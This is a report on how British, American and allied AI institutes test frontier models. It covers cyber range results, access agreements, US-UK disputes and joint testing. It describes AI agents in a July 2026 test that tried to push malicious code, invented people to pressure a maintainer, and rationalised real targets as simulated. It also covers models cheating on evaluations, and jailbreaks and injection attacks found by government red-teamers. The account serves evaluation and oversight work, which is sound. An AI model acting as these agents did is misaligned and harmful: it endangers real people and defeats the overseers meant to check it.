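In December 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which they had carried out before the model's release. They had done the same for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month earlier. Both evaluations compared the new model with existing ones. According to Raconteur's summary, o1 was roughly equal to OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o in technical subjects such as biological research and did worse in general reasoning and coding. It also had problems with reliability and with using its tools. These problems make the lower scores hard to interpret, since o1 might have done better with different tools.

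By spring 2026 the institute was testing models on whole simulated cyberattacks as well as separate hacking tasks. On the hardest set of separate tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today. In under 11 minutes, GPT-5.5 finished a task that might have taken a human expert about 12 hours. It then became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.

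The gap of 2.8 percentage points between the two scores could be due to chance, so it does not show that GPT-5.5 was the better hacker. Each model would have needed around 2,000 independent attempts for a gap that small to stand out clearly. The gap between the two models and an unskilled person was obvious without statistics and mattered far more for policy.

Results from the ranges are less precise because each run is long and testers can afford fewer of them. Mythos reportedly completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs in April. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true success rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is

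(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The three successes prove that the model can complete the attack, but they leave open whether it does so one time in nine or more often than not. The simpler formula taught in schools would be worse still at the extremes, since it gives no uncertainty at all for a model that succeeds every time.

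The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Mythos later completed six runs out of ten. The site could not open the institute's own page and marked the figures as unconfirmed. Even if the figures are right, the improvement is uncertain, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time if nothing had changed. The table below gives the reported results with their Wilson intervals.

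| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos, later test | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos, later test | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy (well-defended company) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 74–100% |
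| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

### The Zero Energy result

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, of the two newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took almost three times as long. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

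The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it. OpenAI rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety framework, and the institute said its results supported that rating. The arrangement would face a harder test if a company underrated its model.

The network differed from a real one in ways that favoured the attacker. It had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an intrusion. The institute had to turn off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was also less realistic because it was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on.

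These faults weaken the claim that the models can defeat good defences. They affect the comparison between models less, provided that all three had the same advantages, because GPT-5.6 Sol still made no progress. The safest reading is that the newest models can take over a fairly well-protected network without human help if nobody is there to stop them. A test with active defenders would show how much difference defenders make.

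### Larger budgets and cheating

The institute's work in 2026 exposed two problems with scores of this kind. Testers normally limit how much computing an agent may use on a task. According to AISI, raising those limits changed how capable the models appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how quickly the frontier seemed to be advancing. An earlier study with the security company Irregular had found that larger budgets led to more successes on cyber tasks. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget the institute tried.

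Zero Energy illustrates the size of the effect. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used at least 73.1 million tokens. If the institute had stopped every run at 50 million, at least six of the 12 successes would have become failures. Reports should therefore always give the token budget with the score. The budget also affects trends like the doubling time for cyber tasks that ministers quoted to Parliament, since part of an apparent rise in capability may come from testers using more tokens. The rise would still be real, because attackers can use more tokens too.

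Cheating inflates scores. A model cheats when it reaches the required result by a route that the task was meant to exclude, such as finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out. An automatic scorer counts this as a success, so testers overestimate the model's skill unless they read the transcripts. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in at least some runs of each of its cyber capability evaluations.

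It can be hard to say what counts as cheating in hacking, because real attackers look for routes that nobody intended. The Zero Energy models exploited a mistake in the network, as a good human attacker would have done. But a model that steals the answer from the testing software has shown that it will ignore the purpose of a task in order to complete it, not that it can attack a company.

### The incident of July 2026

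Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's own tests took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs. The institute had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and was testing them without the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs an agent went beyond the task, and the investigators counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

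In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. It also sent messages to other real people and left accounts and messages online that later agents in the test found and used. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being careful.

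On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The Wilson interval would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because some agents used what others had left behind. The rate is also weak evidence of how such models behave in ordinary use. Their public versions have filters, and the institute said it had no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests.

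The task was badly set up, which partly explains the agents' behaviour. In some runs, the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that there was no solution within the rules. In others, it had everything it needed and still went beyond the rules. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need these instructions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This last failure seems the most instructive, because the institute's main message to others is that capabilities are advancing quickly.

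The institute deserves some credit for its openness afterwards. It published its account a week after the discovery, along with a technical report that Out-Law puts at 35 pages. It told the people affected and worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left. It also said it intended to have METR, the non-profit evaluator, carry out an independent review. Publishing partly served its interests, because the incident supported its warnings about AI, but the report was frank about the institute's mistakes.

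### What changed afterwards

The institute promised to make staff justify internet access for each test, to monitor evaluations as they ran, and to check that agents could solve each task in the intended way. On 1 October it reported on its security changes and the remaining work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. But human attackers have internet access, so an agent tested without it may do worse than it would in the real world. The institute says it is trying to keep the tests as realistic as it can.

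In September the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks similar to those in the incident, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. On 23 October AISI (2026) followed its account of the security failures with an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the original test as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

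Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat a model's misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if its transcript contains the thought that nothing is real. A developer may be tempted to dismiss the result for that reason. The July incident supports the recommendation, because the same excuse would have applied even though the people affected were real.

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The improvement could have come from better training, or the newer models could have detected that they were being tested. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and counting bad actions in another simulation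 would not be enough to tell which is correct.

Other evaluators had similar failures that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real systems, all in tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It then searched roughly 481 million and found no further cases as serious. Martin (2026) adds in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

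## How the institutes get access to unreleased models

The British and American institutes both get unreleased models through voluntary access agreements. The UK institute, for example, could test Mythos 5 and the Astra models because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to supply them. Most of the agreements' terms are private, and "access" can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model itself.

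### Degrees of access

| Degree | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, on the same terms as any customer | How the product behaves, and whether a particular attack gets past its safeguards |
| Early interface | The product before its launch | The same, while the developer can still change it, though the final version may differ |
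| Reduced safeguards | A version with its refusals and filters weakened or switched off | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Internal information | The design of the safeguards, scores from the filters, the company's own test results | Why an attack works, and where similar attacks might succeed |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up the model, to run on the tester's own machines | How easily further training removes the safeguards, and what happens inside the model |

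These degrees of access don't form a strict ranking. A tester with the model's weights but no knowledge of the company's filters could say little about the finished product, because many filters are separate programs that run alongside the model.

A model's safeguards affect what a tester can learn about it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. A tester with only a Fable account could find out how well those safeguards hold, but would learn much less about how well the model can hack, since the safeguards would block many of the attempts.

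A different weakness of early access is that the developer may still be improving the model. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, reports that the UK institute found a substantial gap between the early version of Mythos Preview it first tested and a later one. An early result can therefore understate the capabilities of the model that the public or a group of approved customers eventually gets.

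The evidence is best for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both gave the UK institute models before release, and both let it test without the usual cyber safeguards, as Anthropic confirms for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises the company's account from September 2025. Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations that were never public, internal security information, and data from its classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI described a similar arrangement that month, in which it let British testers read the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations for biological misuse, so that they could see why one attack failed and another succeeded.

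Much less is public about the other developers. NIST's announcement of the latest US agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but does not name the developers.

No company is publicly known to have given an institute the weights of a closed model. Institutes can download the weights of open models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the US center has evaluated. Companies have an obvious reason not to share closed weights, because a spy could steal any extra copy. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly the UK institute's chief scientist, has said the companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. This could be an argument against making more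 copies, but it could also suggest that a well-guarded government copy would add little risk.

Nobody has settled how much access is enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that evaluators and developers have no shared understanding of what "adequate" means. A statement that an institute tested a model before release is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it had, for how long, and with which safeguards.

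### From Bletchley to signed agreements

The first commitments were political promises. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. At Bletchley Park that November, a larger group of companies and governments agreed to work together on testing models before and after release. Their statement was not binding and did not specify what kind of access a company should give, how long before launch, or what would happen if it gave none.

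These gaps soon caused trouble. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies were pressing the UK institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and how it would report back. Two months later Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the institute models to test before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Some of the delay probably had practical causes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. A company had to decide which unfinished version to hand over and how to keep it secure, and the institute was less than six months old. Companies also didn't want to repeat the process for every government that asked.

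Anthropic gave the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, so the difficulties could be overcome. In August the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered access to major new models before and after release. These were memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend but are not enforceable in court. They were still firmer than the Bletchley statement because each recorded a commitment by a named company to a named government body. Within four months, the British and American institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

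The American agreements stayed in place after the change of president, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* notes that the center renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. According to NIST, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government can take part through a group of officials called the TRAINS Taskforce.

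One stated purpose of the agreements is to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", which goes beyond checking whether a model is safe. The timing was also political. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* says the announcement came one day after reports that the administration was considering closer oversight of AI models, perhaps including clearance before release. A company might reasonably have seen a voluntary agreement as the less burdensome option.

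British agreements mix testing with research and commerce. In February 2025, on the day the institute changed its name, ministers announced a partnership with Anthropic. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) attributes the partnership to the government's Sovereign AI unit and describes plans to use AI in public services and scientific research. In one statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hoped the company's assistant, Claude, could help government agencies, and he promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations. The two were not formally linked, but the government was dealing with Anthropic both as a possible supplier and as a company whose models it tested.

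OpenAI signed a partnership with the British government in July 2025 that included sharing more technical information with the institute. Google DeepMind, which had worked with the institute since 2023, signed a research memorandum with it that December. They agreed to study how to monitor a model's reasoning, how AI affects people's wellbeing and what it might do to the economy, and the company promised access to its models and data for this research. The institute also has a research partnership with Microsoft. These arrangements probably give its scientists a longer and closer look at how a company works than a test in the week before a launch would, but they don't necessarily entitle the institute to see the company's next model before release.

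### Companies that supply the tests

Some companies also write tests for the institutes. In February 2025 the US center signed a research and development agreement with Scale AI, an American company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers and governments. The first result, DualChem, came 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions written to have both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject, experts curated the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

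Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. The test does not show that any of them would help a beginner make a weapon. Showing that would require a study of people using the models.

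Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This should make the scores more trustworthy, but it leaves the government relying on a supplier with its own commercial interests. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cared about. Meta, one of the developers Scale tests, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. The center can reduce the problem by checking the questions and scoring the models itself, as long as it keeps enough expert staff.

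### What companies gain and risk

A developer that lets an institute test its model gets skilled work for free. It also benefits from secret weapons knowledge that only governments have, so classified testing matters to the companies as well as to the government.

The goodwill a company earns by cooperating is harder to value. RUSI suggests that a company may profit from being known as a trusted partner of the American government, because that reputation helps it win contracts and sets it apart from rivals. RUSI also questions how voluntary this cooperation is, because each company negotiates with the government alone, and a company already in a dispute with the government has little power to refuse. Anthropic was in that position in 2026, after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk.

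The most obvious drawback of pre-release access is delay. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for the US government to examine certain models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for this in their release plans. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so a 30-day wait would have taken up more than two-fifths of the time between them. The actual delay may be shorter, because a company can run its own final checks while the government runs its tests.

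Leaks are a less likely problem but could be much more serious. Institutes most need the version of a model with its safeguards off, which is also the version criminals would most want. Companies therefore have to trust an institute's computer security as well as its discretion. The July 2026 incident, in which agents under test acted against real people for three days before anyone noticed, probably made that harder.

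That incident also showed that a test can produce findings a company would rather keep private. The UK institute reported publicly that Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions. According to Ticong, Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour both contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. If Anthropic had found a similar result in its own laboratory, it could have chosen not to publish it. Outsiders do not know exactly what the agreements allow an institute to publish, so they cannot easily judge how much bad publicity a developer accepts by signing one.

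### What testing has changed

The clearest benefit so far is better safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the British science department's annual report for 2025–26 as evidence that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The number is encouraging but gives little indication of how serious the vulnerabilities were, since it could include both a trick that gets a model to answer questions on every dangerous subject and one that works on a single question.

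In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that government testers had fooled early versions of its classifiers by adding notes to a conversation, such as a false claim that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic fixed this. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different harmful requests, which disguised the conversation so that the filters did not recognise it. Anthropic redesigned that part of its defences instead of blocking the one attack. The testers succeeded partly because they could see the classifiers' scores and tell when they were getting closer.

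OpenAI's account from the same month concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. The US center found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks an AI agent could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The center found them in July 2025, the month the product went on sale, so the discovery is better evidence of the center's skill than of the value of early testing. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of them led to engineering changes or retraining.

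These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have little reason to publicise flaws they decided not to fix. The accounts are still fairly convincing, because the companies admit to specific mistakes and explain how outsiders found them. They are less informative about what would have happened without the outsiders, since a company's own testers or paid experts might have found some of the same flaws a little later.

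No institute's findings are publicly known to have stopped a release. The UK institute's tests supported OpenAI's decision to rate the Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and OpenAI still released them, with safeguards. Testing may still affect release dates, since a company could postpone a launch by a week to fix a flaw and neither side would need to announce it.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. He used export controls, a power held by his department but not by the testers inside it. RUSI reports that Anthropic suspended the models for all customers because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from other users. The dispute was partly about whether a jailbreak in the models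 was serious. A finding about safeguards can therefore lead to a product being withdrawn if the official who receives it has the power to act.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House

Foreign governments lost access under the June order along with everyone else. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the order covered close allies, many of whom were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in important computer systems. Britain asked for an exemption, but White House officials indicated there was "zero chance" of one (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 that month even though Anthropic had limited the model to selected American organisations, so the institute seemed to have kept a special position.

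On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times, which broke the story, described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Given the slow start of 2024, this can only be true of the period since regular testing began. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations". The company added that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. It did not explain why the group did not include the UK institute, which had tested the previous version.

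The British government avoided a public quarrel. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic". Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had not received the model. But he wrote that it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that week. In private, officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist.

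On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, the White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A senior official also told Politico that these were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

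The security argument has some force, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in American networks, the government has reason to want a head start on fixing them. June's executive order had already provided for American officials to see such models before any other partner. But the order of testing matters less than how much time the second tester gets. Britain loses little by going second if the company waits for both governments, but if the company fixes its launch date and the American review takes most of the month, the UK institute may get a few days or none. That could leave more flaws in the released product, especially if Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is right that the UK institute has more overall capacity than the US center.

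It is less clear that the policy had applied to "every" model. The UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only three weeks earlier, which fits the official's statement only if American agencies had finished with it by then. The request also may not explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. City AM's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (2026) says only that Anthropic "appears to have already followed the request", and nobody has published the date of the request. Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber tests in August, and the institute's embarrassing report on Mythos 5 had come out four weeks before the launch. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and the two organisations later published their investigations of that incident on the same day in October. Anthropic's reference to the US government makes the White House the most likely cause.

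In Anthropic's own simulations, which Ticong describes, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test did not predict behaviour in the real world. The institute lost the chance to check independently, before customers got the model, whether the improvement was real or the new version had simply become better at spotting a simulation. The institute could still use Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, but that version's safeguards would have limited any test of hacking.

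OpenAI and Anthropic introduced other models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, while the request was in force. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to these models. Neither company confirmed whether it had kept them from the institute.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. According to Butcher's summary of the report, the institute was regaining access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this behind the scenes. Narayan was due to give a speech the next day arguing that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves, so the British government had evidently not agreed to keep quiet in return for access. A Reuters article in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of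 AI models* (2026), described the change as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. The change came two days after Trump's AI task force had told developers to report security incidents.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The disruption lasted 40 days counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, and it may have started earlier, since the institute would normally have received the model before the launch.

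Before the reversal, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start" and said that a British AI strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years would not be serious. He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that foreign testing can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the episode that governments should make testing compulsory. The quick reversal counts somewhat against McBride's forecast, because a government determined to withhold its models from foreign testers would probably not have given way after a few weeks of lobbying.

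Three years of building trust with the companies did not protect the institute's access. Anthropic and OpenAI could both have wanted British tests and still have complied with a request from the US government, which licenses their exports and buys their products. The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies. Its scientists have much less influence over the government than over the companies, and it was a minister who got the access back.

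The reversal allowed the companies to share their models but did not require them to. In November, OpenAI used that permission to supply GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

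## How the national institutes work together

The institutes negotiate with AI companies separately, but they compare their testing methods through an international network. Governments agreed at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 to build the network, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya did not sign the Seoul statement, and two of the signatories, Germany and Italy, are not members.

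### From "safety" to "measurement"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out the founders' plans to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, where inclusion means sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development. It qualifies all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share anything in particular.

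In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade news service MLex pointed out the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

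The network's purpose shifted somewhat. In 2024 the founders wrote mostly about understanding risks and reducing harm, though they also mentioned the benefits of AI. By 2026 the members presented good measurement largely as a way to build trust so that businesses and governments would adopt AI. The daily work changed less, because the network had concentrated on testing methods from the start. It had also been meeting alongside machine-learning conferences since July 2025. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. A neutral name for the network probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in, though the members did not give that as a reason.

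### Testing agents in nine languages

Joint tests are the network's most substantial product. The third, published in July 2025, was larger than the first two and the first to examine AI agents. Eight countries and the European Commission took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the teams ran the tests.

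For the first strand, the organisers took most of their tasks from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. Some of the public tasks were meant for chatbots, so the organisers changed requests such as "write instructions to do x" into "do x". They also wrote simulated tools for the agents to use, which kept mistakes from affecting real people. They ended up with 156 tasks and 132 tools, which the national teams translated from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

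Singapore ran the tasks on two models. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. People fluent in the language marked the same records on a separate sheet so that the models' judgments would not influence them. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request or completed a harmless one without doing damage. Some of the harmless tasks contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

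The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%. In an earlier exercise that tested conversations instead of agents, some pass rates had reached 99%. The models and topics were different, so the lower rates are only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The pass rate also reflected competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail a harmless task by using a tool wrongly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

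The Canadian team found an example of this problem in Farsi. When the user's request was harmless, the models were safer in Farsi than in English, even when someone had planted a malicious instruction. The team suspected that the models were just worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, because it also saw many more failed tool calls in that language. It expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved, although the scores alone suggested the opposite.

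The exercise taught the participants several things about comparing results:

- Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, and the tool then failed. A difference between two languages could therefore come from the translation.
- The judge models disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. Two institutes with different judges could give the same agent different scores.
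- Each model attempted each task once. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the gaps between languages.

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They started with identical settings, then changed one at a time. Most changes, including doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million, made little difference. The budget result is now out of date, since the UK institute found in 2026 that stronger models kept improving with far larger budgets. Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. They appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, and may have made both models look weaker than they were.

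Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did matter. Seah and colleagues name Model E as the model sensitive to it in their statistical analysis but Model F in their key findings, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also names Model F. The detailed results point to Model E, so someone probably swapped the labels in the summary. It's a small slip, but a reader who saw only the summary would adjust the temperature for the wrong model.

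The United States did not take part in these tests, although it had helped lead the first exercise in 2024. According to the Australian Government, it did attend the meeting in Vancouver where the network published the results. It also had an indirect influence, since the cybersecurity teams used the US center's version of one set of tasks and the network later based much of its written guidance on a NIST document.

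### What the members agree on

The network summarised its San Diego discussions in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its typical performance
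- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and make the test resemble real use
- consider different languages and cultures

Few scientists would object to any of these, but they are useful because a government can now point to them when a company or private tester publishes a score without saying how it got it. The members left five questions open, including the harder ones. By the time they met in Seoul in July 2026, individual institutes had published papers on three of them, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises.

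| Question left open in February | Position in July |
|---|---|
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, not just models? | Singapore's institute proposed realistic test environments and a mix of rule-based, AI and human scoring |
| What should evaluators share? | Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that would help attackers or contaminate tests |
| What should they do first when resources are short? | France's institute advised starting from the decision that the result will inform, with light tests before deep ones |
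| Should tests start from a theory of how harm would occur? | Still open |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Still open |

In July, the network's members also completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's initials, NAAIMES. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring. Its most useful advice is that, when comparing models, evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria but need not always use the same prompts. If the aim is to measure the most each model can do, a prompt that suits one model and confuses another makes the comparison less fair.

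The guidance doesn't cover safeguard tests, agents, studies of how much a model helps a person, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. This leaves out most of the work the UK institute is known for. Automatic tests are a sensible place to begin, since new evaluators will probably run them first, but the members have so far agreed in detail only on this easier part of their field. They plan to work on agents next.

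### Agreements between pairs of countries

Institutes usually do their more sensitive work in pairs. The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. They evaluated two unreleased models together later that year, and in July 2026 they assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by the 27th. After that, nobody would be able to withdraw the model. The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July, in time to warn defenders. CAISI (2026) reports the main results:

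| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average progress through 32 steps | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | Not given in figures |
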